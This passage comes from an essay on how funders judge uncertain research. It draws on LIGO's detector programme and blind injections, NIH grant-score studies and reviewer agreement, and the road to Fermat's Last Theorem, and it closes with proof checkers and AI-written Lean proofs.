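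In 1983 an NSF advisory committee supported a substantial investment, but warned that nobody knew how strong the signals would be and that the full-sized detector would be a large leap from anything yet built. In January 1987 a second panel encouraged the NSF to build two full-scale detectors far apart, but insisted that the project first find a single director. The Scientist's *Going After Gravity* reports that the NSF then approved $10.6 million over 30 months, a small fraction of the cost of construction.

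Congress was harder to convince. According to *LIGO* (1999), a retrospective from the American Institute of Physics, a member of a House subcommittee asked in 1990 what the great loss would be if nobody built LIGO. Congress provided only $500,000 for research that year. In March 1991 Tyson, by then a prominent critic, told the House science committee that LIGO would not be sensitive enough to measure the waves and that small projects would be a better use of the money. His testimony appears in The Scientist's *Notebook*, which put the proposed cost at $211 million. Walter Massey, the NSF's director at the time, later told UChicago News that many astronomers also wanted the money for telescopes or other less risky work. Congress nevertheless granted the full request of $23.5 million for 1992.

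These critics may still have thought gravitational waves were worth looking for. Fischer argues that an overseer has to assess the proposed facility as well as the scientific question, because there may be several ways to answer a question and one facility may answer several questions. The choice is harder because there is no agreed way to compare the value of different kinds of knowledge. Fischer also favours experiments that have many uses and build on existing practice. LIGO did well on uses, since it could test general relativity and open a new way of observing the universe, but less well on building on existing practice, because it was about a hundred times the size of the prototypes.

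Some critics wanted a 200-metre instrument first, according to a 1994 Congressional Research Service report that AIP quotes. It would have been a useful, less expensive test of the technology, but with almost no chance of a detection. With equally good mirrors and lasers, an instrument with arms one-twentieth as long can detect an event from only one-twentieth of the distance, so it covers one eight-thousandth of the volume of space. The NSF would still have had to pay for the large instrument afterwards.

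The NSF could also judge the project's management. AIP reported that Senate appropriators in 1994 barred LIGO from spending any of its 1995 money until the NSF's governing board had approved a new management plan. Barry Barish, the new director, reorganised the project and raised the construction budget to almost $300 million, which the board approved in full.

### A first detector that would probably hear nothing

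The largest remaining uncertainty, which work on the mirrors could not settle, was how often detectable collisions happen. LIGO's leaders responded by planning two detectors in succession. Barish (2017), in *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, II*, says that Initial LIGO would use technology the laboratories had mostly demonstrated and would make a detection "possible", while Advanced LIGO would be at least ten times as sensitive and make one "probable". Both would use the same buildings and vacuum pipes.

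A detector that is ten times as sensitive can detect events ten times as far away, so it covers a thousand times the volume and should detect roughly a thousand times as many events. Slides from LIGO (2016) give predictions for Advanced LIGO of 0.1 to 1,000 events a year. Dividing by a thousand gives between one event in ten thousand years and one a year for Initial LIGO. If events arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of detecting none in $t$ years of data is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The chance of detecting none in one full year of Initial LIGO data would therefore be at least 0.37, and close to 1 if the low estimates were right.

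Initial LIGO completed six observing runs over roughly a decade and detected no waves, so Tyson's warning was correct for this instrument. But the lack of detections was weak evidence against the programme, because the plan had allowed for it from the start. The noise fell from run to run until it came very close to the design goal, which gave the NSF the evidence it needed that the team could build what it had promised. While Initial LIGO was running, the NSF also paid for research on the second detector, and it used the collaboration's own lists of required research to guide its reviews of proposals.

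A lack of detections from Advanced LIGO would have been much harder to interpret. Two full years of data without an event would have ruled out the high estimates, but at 0.1 events a year, the chance of detecting nothing in that time would still have been 0.82. The NSF could have had to decide whether to pay for another tenfold improvement even if the detector had worked perfectly.

### The fake signal of September 2010

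Even with a working detector, researchers can make mistakes if they are too eager or too cautious about claiming a detection. LIGO and its European partner Virgo tested their researchers with *blind injections*, in which a few members could secretly add fake signals to the detectors. Those members recorded what they had added, or that they had added nothing, in a sealed envelope. LIGO has published an account of the best-known test.

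On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared, with the rising frequency that two merging stars or black holes would produce. The scientists on duty knew that it might be fake but treated it as real. They sent out alerts so that telescopes could search the part of the sky it seemed to come from, near the constellation Canis Major, and nicknamed the signal the Big Dog. Over the following months the analysts estimated that noise would produce such a signal only once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee checked their work, and the collaboration's members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, with 300 people in the room, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

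The uncertainty was useful because scientists had to take both possibilities seriously, whether they hoped for a discovery or suspected a trick. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe this as a remedy for confirmation bias, since whatever people believed, they had "reason to doubt it". Two analysts recalled in Nautilus that they swung daily between exhilaration and exhaustion.

The test showed that the collaboration could find a signal of this kind and agree on what it was. It also showed that the injection team had used old software with an outdated model of the wave and a wrong sign in the signal for one detector, which was why the source seemed to lie in the wrong part of the sky. The analysts could discover this because their model was different. If both teams had used the same wrong model, the fake signal would have matched the analysis and no one would have noticed the error.

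For the same reason, a blind injection cannot show that real waves look like the fake ones, or that there are any to detect. It also provides little information about signals that nobody has thought to simulate. The collaboration found the Big Dog because it knew what shape of signal to look for. Slides from ICRR (2011), a Japanese research institute, show that a second search, which did not assume a merger, estimated that noise would produce such a signal about every three years. That was too often to count as a detection.

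### September 2015

On 14 September 2015, within days of the start of data-taking, Advanced LIGO recorded another rising signal. Many of the scientists who knew about it assumed it was a fake, according to a technical note from LIGO. Slides by Evans (2015) record that this time nobody had injected a signal, and that the team did not yet know how to inject one with the new detector. The investigators then considered whether somebody could have tampered with the data, the control computers or the hardware.

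To estimate how often noise alone would produce such a match, the analysts compared data from the two sites recorded too far apart in time for a single wave to have reached both. Weber had used delays in a similar way. By repeating the comparison with many different delays, the analysts turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of more than 67,000 years of background. They concluded that noise would produce a match this strong less than once in 22,500 years. The signal's shape agreed with general relativity's prediction for two merging black holes, each about 30 times as massive as the Sun.

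Many in the collaboration had expected to detect neutron stars first, because astronomers had already found pairs of them in our galaxy. Nobody could make a firm prediction for black holes. The detectors have since registered more than 300 gravitational-wave signals, according to The UnPopulist's *The Administration’s Foolish War on Basic Science*.

The NSF could oversee LIGO for so long because it could use a well-tested theory to decide what sensitivity to ask for, and the team could measure that sensitivity at every stage. The funder of the nuclear-waste canisters has no equation for predicting ten thousand years of corrosion from three years of data. But the NSF was also lucky that detectable events were frequent enough, because it could not measure their rate beforehand. If the true rate had been 0.1 events a year, the NSF could have made every decision for the same reasons, and an equally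 good detector would have picked up about one event in a decade.

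## Grant panels: expert scores compared with later results

Most research funders have no measure of a project's progress toward its goal comparable to LIGO's sensitivity. Instead they ask experts to score proposals, usually before the work has begun. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has relied mainly on this method since the Second World War. It has kept the scores, so researchers can compare them with what the grants later produced.

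### From reviews to a percentile

The NIH's main grant for a single project, the R01, typically lasts up to five years. About 200 committees of scientists, called study sections, judge the applications. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes the process in 2007 and 2008. Three reviewers read each application in depth and gave it preliminary scores. The committee then met to discuss roughly the better half of its applications. All eligible members, not just the three reviewers, scored each application discussed, and the NIH averaged those scores.

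The NIH turned this average into a *percentile score*, the percentage of the section's applications that did at least as well. Lower scores are better, and a score of 5 puts an application in the top 5 percent. Ranking applications within each section prevents them from getting more money because their committee was lenient, but it assumes that lenient and harsh committees receive equally good applications.

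The NIH's institutes, which hold the budgets, mostly funded applications in order of percentile. In those two years they funded 17.4 percent of 39,337 new applications, including about 95 percent of those in the top 10 percentiles and 57 percent of those between the 15th and 20th percentiles. About 15 percent of the awards went to applications that would not have been funded on scores alone.

### Two analyses of the same grants

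In a 2015 paper, Li and Agha studied 137,215 R01 grants awarded from 1980 through 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations those papers received up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints the paper with notes.

A simple link between scores and output would not show that the reviewers had judged the science well. They might just favour famous applicants, who would publish well anyway. Li and Agha therefore compared grants from the same study section and year, then adjusted for more and more of what a reviewer could learn from the applicant's CV. This table gives the change in output that went with a score about 10 points worse, which is one standard deviation:

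| What Li and Agha held constant | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −14.6% | −18.6% |
| Study section, year and NIH institute | −8.8% | −19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | −7.4% | −15.2% |
| Also career stage, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | −7.3% | −14.8% |

With everything else held constant, a worse score also went with 19 percent fewer papers in the top 1 percent by citations and 14 percent fewer patents. The reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' records.

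Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. They divided these grants into a more-cited half and a less-cited half, and calculated the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a grant picked at random from the more-cited half has a better score than one picked at random from the other half, counting a tie as half a win. The AUC was 0.54, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0.5 is chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of zero, the best possible, 334 (17 percent) earned no citations.

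Both results can be right. The average grant in Li and Agha's data earned 291 citations, so the 18.6 percent drop in the first row of the table is about 54 citations. That difference is easy to detect among 137,000 grants, but it is less than a tenth of the standard deviation between grants, which was 574. The scores therefore account for only about 1 percent of the variance in citations, and Fang and colleagues also arrived at about 1 percent. A funder can use the scores to predict that one large batch of grants will earn more citations than another, but they are very little help in choosing between two particular grants.

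How well scores predict results also depends on the range of scores studied. Panels can usually tell a sound proposal from a seriously flawed one, but Fang and colleagues had removed most of the weaker proposals. In both analyses, scores predicted best at the top of the range. Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, while grants with neighbouring scores from 3 to 20 were hard to tell apart. Li and Agha found that, after adjusting for applicants' qualifications, grants scoring near 0 produced about twice as many papers in the top 0.1 percent as grants scoring near 10. Between scores of 20 and 30 there was almost no difference. Panels seem able to recognise a few exceptional proposals but not to rank the many good ones below them, where the NIH has to set its funding cutoff.

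Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, suspects that the two teams' results differ partly because Fang and colleagues used raw citation counts, which a few grants with thousands of citations could dominate. He prefers Li and Agha's use of percentage changes, but thinks neither analysis makes the scores look very informative. Such outliers cannot explain the AUC of 0.54, because it depends only on whether a grant's citations are above or below the median, so a grant just above the median counts as much as one with ten thousand citations.

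### The proposals nobody funded

Both teams studied only grants that the NIH had funded. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH office that manages most of the panels, argue that this makes such studies invalid as tests of peer review. They give the example of a screening test for trainee pilots. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training across all candidates, but at only 0.18 among the 13 percent with the best scores. The test was just as good in both cases, but the top scorers were too similar for it to tell them apart.

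They also point out that the institutes pick the most promising of the lower-scoring applications and negotiate changes to them before paying. These projects probably do better than their scores would suggest, which further weakens the measured link between scores and results. This is a fair defence of the panels, but it shows only that the scores could be much better at sorting all the applications than the measured link suggests, not that they are.

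A grant itself helps a scientist produce papers, so following up the rejected applicants would not show how well the panels had judged. The closest thing to a proper test came in 2009, when the US economic stimulus gave the NIH $1.7 billion for projects it would normally have turned down. Clancy describes a study by Park, Lee and Kim, who found that normally funded projects produced 13 percent more papers than stimulus projects. A normally funded project also had a 7 percent chance of producing one of the most-cited 5 percent of papers in the study, compared with 4 percent for a stimulus project. The projects that panels rated higher therefore did better, but not by much, and they included the exceptional proposals that panels recognise most easily.

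Reviews of rejected journal papers can also be compared with later results, because authors can publish those papers elsewhere. Clancy also describes a study of three leading medical journals in which papers with better reviews tended to receive slightly more citations, even among the rejected papers. Yet the journals had rejected the 14 papers in the sample that later became the most cited.

### How far reviewers agree

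If two experts give the same proposal very different scores, at least one of the scores is a poor guide to its merit. Statisticians measure agreement with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{proposals}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{proposals}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Inter-rater reliability is 1 if reviewers of the same proposal always give it the same score, and close to 0 if their scores are no more alike than scores for different proposals.

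*Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) cites intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for research areas at the Austrian Science Fund. The American figures are for one reviewer's score, whereas the Austrian figures are for the average of about 2.8 reviews and come from *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012). A single Austrian reviewer's score had an ICC of 0.18 in the biosciences, 0.32 in the humanities and 0.26 overall, so individual scores at the two funders are about equally unreliable.

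Averaging helps because individual errors partly cancel out. If one review has an ICC of $\rho$, the average of $k$ independent reviews has

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With 2.8 reviews, the overall Austrian figure rises from 0.26 to 0.50.

In the largest recent study of the subject, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (September 2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed the 89,284 that met conditions they had set in advance. The reliability (ICC) of a single review was 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder, and the reliability of an application's average score was 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application instead of their usual 3 to 5.

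The team had expected subject specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists' scores differed by about 15 percent more. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications, so correcting every reviewer's scores for general harshness or leniency would have reduced it by only about 1.5 percent. This may explain why individual feedback did not bring scores closer together in the 2021 trial, in which 42 reviewers received either a report comparing their own scoring with the committee's or a general report.

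Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, studied 24,897 proposals to a European Union programme and found that reviewers' scores for the same proposal typically differed from their average by only about 5 points out of 100. Close scores are not always a good sign, because reviewers who give nearly every proposal a similar score will also be close together. In Norway, the funder whose reviewers differed least also had the lowest intraclass correlation (ICC), because its applications received such similar scores that small differences between reviewers were enough to change the ranking.

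### What low agreement does to a ranking

Suppose that a score is a proposal's true merit plus a random error, the model that *The effect of the scale of grant scoring on ranking accuracy* uses. True merit varies between proposals with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 8.7 points. A single review then has an ICC of 0.25, about the same as in Austria. Averaging three reviews reduces the error to 5 points, and averaging twelve reduces it to 2.5. The table shows how often the better of two proposals gets the higher average score:

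| Difference in true merit | 3 reviewers | 12 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 98% | over 99% |
| 5 points | 76% | 92% |
| 2 points | 61% | 71% |

Three reviewers are plenty to tell a strong proposal from a weak one. When most of the proposals are good, however, the differences are more like those in the last row, and a panel with even four times as many reviewers is wrong more than a quarter of the time. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found a similar pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer proposals, but for only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones.

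"True merit" in this example means the average score that a very large number of reviewers would give. If a whole field is mistaken about what will work, a larger panel will make the same mistake more consistently.

### When disagreement is worth having

Reviewers may also disagree because they know different things. Funders often choose reviewers with different expertise, so that a statistician can catch what a surgeon misses, and near-perfect agreement could mean that all the reviewers are missing the same problems. A panel might also split over an unusual idea because experts disagree about whether it is a breakthrough or a mistake. Averaging the scores would hide such proposals, which a funder looking for breakthroughs should examine again.

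*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 funded biomedical applications, most of them scored by panels of about ten people. Applications with wider disagreement among reviewers did not tend to have more citations, but those with better average scores did. However, the funders had chosen these applications by average score, so proposals that half the panel hated would rarely have been funded, and the study could not include many of them.

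At least some disagreement arises because individual reviewers are inconsistent. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) asked 83 experienced reviewers to score the same short proposal summaries twice, two weeks apart. The ICC between a reviewer's first and second overall scores was 0.61 for an outstanding proposal and zero for one with a risky method. Only 26 people scored the risky proposal twice, so the exact figure means little, but a reviewer's expertise doesn't change in two weeks, so it can't explain the inconsistency. The judgements were least stable for the risky proposal, which is worrying because funders most need help with proposals of that kind.

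### Whether citations measure progress

All these comparisons judge panels by how well their scores predict citations. The NIH's target is better health, however, and citations are a proxy for it, just as extra heartbeats were a proxy for survival. Lindner and Nakamura argue that citations are a poor proxy. Scientists often cite a paper because it supports their argument, so striking positive results collect more citations than equally sound studies that found little. Some papers with more than a thousand citations have turned out to be wrong.

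Rising citation counts can also make a panel look better than it is. The number of citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while NIH grants became harder to get. Later grants therefore tend to have both better scores and more citations, even if the panels cannot tell which projects will do well. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year, but Fang and colleagues could not adjust the citations for year.

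The reviewers and the people who later cite the work belong to the same field, which is harder to correct for. Cardiologists in 1985 would probably have given high scores to proposals for suppressing extra heartbeats, and other cardiologists would have cited the papers. The scores would have predicted the citations well, even though the treatment would not have saved the patients. Patents are a somewhat more independent measure, because companies own most of those that build on NIH research, but a company can patent a drug that doesn't work. Li and Agha would have liked to link the grants to health and survival, but that was too difficult.

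A weak link between reviewers' scores and later citations does not prove that the reviewers judged badly. They may have been looking for something else, such as sound methods. Clancy discusses a study of a sociology journal whose reviewers commented mostly on the quality of a paper's argument and hardly ever on its likely influence. But grant reviewers seldom find out what became of the proposals they scored, so they lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require.

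### Drawing lots

If panels cannot rank good proposals, funders can use a *partial lottery*, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, report that the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major funder to do this in 2013, for grants intended to support transformative ideas. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation has tried a version in which the panel first picks out the few proposals that everyone considers exceptional. That version fits the NIH evidence better, since the scores were most useful at the very top.

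Drawing lots should save reviewers from arguing over tiny differences, and it gives an unknown applicant with a good proposal the same chance as a famous applicant. It doesn't seem to save applicants time, because in pilot studies they spent just as long on their proposals. Of 126 applicants in a New Zealand survey, 63 percent accepted a lottery for exploratory grants, but only 40 percent accepted one for other grants.

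A lottery has a drawback, because even a weak signal adds up over many grants. Suppose a funder can afford half of the applications in the top 20 percentiles. The average percentile would be about 5 if it funded the better-scoring half and about 10 if it drew lots. Fang and colleagues found that each additional percentile point went with about 10 fewer citations, so the lottery would lose about 50 citations per grant, or around a sixth of the average in Li and Agha's data. That is probably an overestimate, especially if the funder picks out the exceptional proposals first. Fang and colleagues, who support a lottery, can be right that the scores barely help with any single choice, even if using the scores improves the whole portfolio. Whether the gain is worth the reviewers' time depends on how much citations are worth, and nobody has yet shown that a lottery leads to better or worse science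 in the long run.

### Backing people for longer

Another response is to choose scientists instead of projects and give them time to fail. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large US charity, appoints biomedical researchers for renewable terms and lets them change direction. In the period covered by the main study of the programme, terms lasted five years instead of the current seven, the first review was fairly lenient, and researchers who lost their appointment got money to wind down their work. An R01 holder, by contrast, has to describe the project in advance and may need results within three or four years to win a renewal.

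*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 Hughes investigators with 393 similar scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but mostly depended on ordinary grants. It weighted the groups statistically to make their earlier records alike. The Hughes investigators published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

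The study cannot show that patience was the cause, because the institute also provided more money and prestige, and its selectors may have recognised who was about to do great work from signs that a publication record does not capture. Under this approach, somebody still has to judge which people to choose. Germany's Max Planck Society gives its institute directors similar freedom, and Gigerenzer and colleagues note that 82 percent of them were men in 2021.

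### Stopping early

A funder can also accept that its first choices will often be wrong and keep reviewing projects after funding them. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds risky energy technology, such as new kinds of batteries. Its programme directors agree technical milestones with each team, review progress every few months, and can change a project's goals and budget or end it early. Goldstein and Kearney studied the agency's internal records in *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020) and found that directors often revised projects and ended some early.

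In a separate study, the same two researchers found that ARPA-E's directors were more willing to fund proposals that divided the reviewers than a simple average of the scores would suggest, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. Being able to stop projects early makes this more reasonable, because a bad choice costs a year or two of funding instead of the full amount.

Goldstein and Kearney's work shows how an agency can manage risk in this way, but not that the agency stopped the right projects, because a project that ends early leaves no result to compare with the decision. The method also needs milestones that a doomed project would probably miss. A battery team can measure how much energy its prototype stores, and a year without improvement is evidence against the design. A biologist whose first two years of experiments have failed may be on the wrong track or close to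 a discovery, and the failures look much the same in either case. The Hughes institute's patience makes sense for research like the biologist's but would be expensive for the battery project.

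## Early hunches and how they turned out: Fermat's Last Theorem and other records

A mathematician halfway to a proof has nothing like a battery engineer's prototype to measure, but other mathematicians can check each step, often with near certainty. The history of mathematics therefore shows what people can tell about a line of work when all they know is that its results are correct.

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if $n$ is greater than 2. He added that he had a marvellous proof, which the margin was too small to hold. Nobody has found that proof, and he was probably mistaken in thinking he had one. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove the claim, which they call Fermat's Last Theorem.

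### Kummer's regular primes

It is enough to prove the theorem for the exponent 4, which Fermat did, and for every odd prime $p$. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy that he had proved the remaining cases. He used complex numbers to split $a^p+b^p$ into $p$ factors, and assumed that numbers of this kind factor into primes in only one way, as whole numbers do. Ernst Kummer had already shown that this is false for some $p$.

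Kummer then found an argument that works whenever $p$ is *regular*, which roughly means that the failure of unique factorisation is too mild to affect the argument. The only irregular primes below 100 are 37, 59 and 67, so he had proved the theorem for all the other odd primes below 100 and many beyond. Later mathematicians extended his methods to irregular primes case by case, and by 1993 they had used computers to confirm the theorem for every exponent up to four million. Infinitely many exponents remained, so checking more of them could never have proved the whole theorem.

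Even in hindsight, it is hard to say whether Kummer was on a path to a proof. In the 1950s Kenkichi Iwasawa built a new theory on the number systems Kummer had studied, and Andrew Wiles, who eventually proved the theorem, was an expert in that theory. In *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, Wiles (1995) describes drawing on Iwasawa's ideas but having to largely replace them. Kummer's work did help, but about 140 years later and in a completely different kind of proof.

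### Ribet's reduction

The successful proof went through elliptic curves, which are the solutions of certain cubic equations, such as $y^2+y=x^3-x^2$. One can count an elliptic curve's points using only remainders after division by a prime $q$. This curve has five points for $q=2$, five for $q=3$ and five for $q=5$, including one extra point "at infinity". Subtracting each count from $q+1$ gives −2, −1 and 1. The same numbers appear in an expression that seems to have nothing to do with the curve:

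$$X\prod_{m=1}^{\infty}(1-X^m)^2(1-X^{11m})^2 = X-2X^2-X^3+2X^4+X^5+\cdots$$

The coefficients of $X^2$, $X^3$ and $X^5$ are −2, −1 and 1, and the match continues for every prime except 11. Ribet uses this example in *Galois Representations and Modular Forms* and calls the match astounding. The product comes from a *modular form*, a function with an unusual amount of symmetry. A curve that matches a modular form in this way is called *modular*. The modularity conjecture is that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. It grew out of work by Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Wiles, it became widely known only in 1967, when André Weil published it as an exercise for the reader.

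In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey connected the conjecture to Fermat. If some $a^p+b^p=c^p$ had a solution, one could write down the elliptic curve

$$y^2=x(x-a^p)(x+b^p)$$

Frey suspected that this curve could not be modular, but his proof was incomplete. Jean-Pierre Serre stated the missing piece as a conjecture, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in the summer of 1986. If Frey's curve were modular, it would correspond to a modular form of a very simple type, and none exist. Frey's curve is also *semistable*, a technical condition that many elliptic curves meet. So anyone who proved that all semistable curves are modular would have proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

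A *reduction* is a proof that the target follows from some other statement $A$. It is the strongest kind of intermediate result an overseer is likely to see before the target itself, because the link to the target is certain. Cardiologists had no such certainty when they hoped that drugs that reduced extra heartbeats would also reduce deaths, and the drugs also caused harm in another way. In contrast, Fermat's theorem had to be true if modularity held for semistable curves, so the chance of proving the theorem was at least as high as the chance of proving modularity.

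But a reduction does not show that anyone can prove $A$. The statement may be false, or true but much harder to prove than the original statement. Reductions can also be worthless, since every statement follows from itself and from any number of stronger ones. Ribet's reduction was valuable because mathematicians had separate evidence for modularity. They had verified it numerically in many cases, and Weil had given theoretical reasons for it.

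### How experts rated modularity

Ribet proved that the modularity conjecture implies Fermat's Last Theorem. In *News Item for the Notices*, he recalls that this convinced mathematicians that the theorem must be true, because they expected to prove modularity someday, though they thought such a proof was "far from imminent". The Abel Prize (2016) citation for Wiles describes the conjecture as "widely believed to be completely inaccessible" at the time. If a funder had asked number theorists in 1987 whether to pay for an attempt, they would probably have said it was a waste of money.

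Both accounts date from after Wiles had announced his proof, when it was tempting to exaggerate how hopeless the problem had seemed. Neither gives a probability that somebody wrote down in 1986. Even if the experts thought success very unlikely, one success doesn't prove them wrong. If they had given each of twenty such problems a 5 percent chance of being solved within ten years, they should have expected about one to be solved.

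### The gap and the repair

Wiles started work as soon as he heard of Ribet's result. In the spring of 1991 he found a way to compare two algebraic objects that the problem depended on, which he considers the turning point of the proof. Mathematicians had known only finitely many essentially different modular curves before his method gave infinitely many.

Wiles still had to bound the size of another object. He had been developing his own approach, but in August 1991 he learned of a construction by Matthias Flach and switched to extending it. By May 1993 he believed the proof was complete, and in June he presented it in three lectures in Cambridge. His colleague Nicholas Katz then checked the manuscript, and his questions led Wiles to discover that the extension of Flach's construction was incomplete and possibly wrong.

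Richard Taylor joined Wiles in January 1994 to repair the proof. They failed, tried a different argument and got stuck again at the end of August. Taylor still thought the original argument might be salvageable, so in September Wiles took one last look at it, partly to work out exactly why it failed. On the 19th he saw that the approach he had dropped in 1991 would work.

In February, the mathematician Henri Darmon had encouraged Wiles to reconsider his old argument. Wiles ignored the advice because he "continued to believe that the Euler system approach was the correct one", meaning the approach based on Flach's work. He knew the problem better than anyone, but he had been wrong about the best route for three years. Those years still helped, because while trying to extend Flach's work he noticed the special prime numbers that made the old approach succeed.

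In August 1994, an overseer would have seen a famous proof with a gap in it. In a lecture that month, when the theorem was still officially a conjecture, Ribet stressed the infinite set of modular curves. This set was good evidence of progress because earlier methods had never produced one and it brought Wiles closer to the statement he needed. Confirmation of the theorem for four million exponents was much weaker evidence, since mathematicians could have achieved that without any idea of how to prove the theorem. Wiles and Taylor completed the proof that autumn, and in 1999 four mathematicians announced a proof of modularity for all elliptic curves (Darmon, 2007, *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced*).

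### The Mertens conjecture and Hilbert's programme

The Mertens conjecture came with a reduction too. Give each whole number a score of 0 if the square of a prime divides it, and otherwise +1 or −1 depending on whether it has an even or an odd number of prime factors. Let $M(n)$ be the total of the scores up to $n$. For example, $M(10)=-1$. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured, after checking every number up to 10,000, that

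$$|M(n)|<\sqrt{n}\quad\text{for all } n>1$$

The Mertens conjecture says that $|M(n)| < \sqrt{n}$ for every $n > 1$, where $M(n)$ is the sum of the Möbius function up to $n$. Mathematicians knew that it would imply the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. By the 1980s computers had confirmed the bound for every number up to several billion. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture by showing that $M(n)/\sqrt{n}$ exceeds 1.06 for some $n$, though they could not identify one. The implication was still correct, but it could no longer be used to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

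The computations were misleading because the ratio probably grows without limit, but so slowly that the growth doesn't show in the first few billion numbers. Albert Ingham had already given a theoretical reason to doubt the conjecture in 1942. An overseer would have done better to ask about his argument than to have another billion cases checked.

David Hilbert's programme failed for a different reason. In the 1920s he wanted to put mathematics into a formal system and prove, using only elementary reasoning, that the system could never produce a contradiction. His followers made progress. In 1929, for instance, Mojżesz Presburger showed that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is consistent and also complete, which means that every statement in its language can be proved or disproved. Hilbert believed that a consistency proof for ordinary arithmetic was close.

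In 1931 Kurt Gödel published a proof that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Most logicians concluded that Hilbert's programme was impossible as he had stated it, because such a system already contains the elementary reasoning he wanted to use to prove it consistent. Presburger's theorem is still correct, but his system lacks multiplication and is too weak for Gödel's argument to apply. Like the other early successes, his theorem dealt with an easy case where the obstacle didn't exist, so he could have proved it whether or not Hilbert's larger aim was achievable.

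### Pólya's patterns

In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), the mathematician George Pólya tried to describe how people reasonably come to believe a conjecture before they can prove it. He started from the pattern that if $A$ implies $B$, and $B$ turns out to be true, then $A$ becomes more credible. He added that $A$ gains much more credibility if $B$ seemed unlikely beforehand than if $B$ was expected anyway. Confirming a new kind of consequence also counts for more than confirming another of the same kind.

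Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If $A$ implies $B$, then

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If $A$ implies $B$, confirming $B$ multiplies the probability of $A$ by 5 when $B$ had a probability of 0.2, but by only about 1.01 when $B$ had a probability of 0.99. After the Mertens conjecture had been checked for the first billion numbers, the next million cases were already very likely to hold, so confirming them added little support for the conjecture.

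Pólya claimed only that his patterns show which way belief should move. How far it should move depends on each person's background knowledge, so two sensible mathematicians can accept the same pattern and still disagree about whether a conjecture is probable. The patterns also mislead people who choose to test the consequences they expect to hold, or the easiest cases, as Hilbert's followers did.

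Pólya's patterns help judge whether a statement is true, but a funder needs to know whether a particular group can prove it. Strong evidence on the first question can leave the second entirely open, as it did for Fermat's Last Theorem between 1986 and 1993.

### What a proof checker can settle

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Mathematicians have to write the proof in a formal language, which can take far longer than writing it for human readers. If Wiles had tried to formalize his proof in 1993, the checker would have rejected the faulty step. The rejection could not have shown whether he should repair that step or go back to his old approach.

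A proof that passes a formal proof checker may still not prove what its author intended, because somebody has to translate the original claim into the formal language. A mistake in a definition can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. People therefore still need to read the statement and its definitions, though they can leave the proof to the checker.

AI systems have made this more important. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By 2026 AI systems were writing proofs of new research results, some of them in a form that Lean can check. Once Lean has checked a proof, an overseer can accept it as correct without trusting the system that wrote it.

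But this may make correct lemmas weaker evidence that the work is heading toward its target. When a long proof took a good mathematician a year, it at least showed that someone competent had thought it worth the time. If a system can produce hundreds of correct lemmas around a problem overnight, an overseer learns little from their existence. A lemma that completes a reduction to something people can already prove is still extremely valuable, however little effort it took to produce.

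### The hunches nobody hears about

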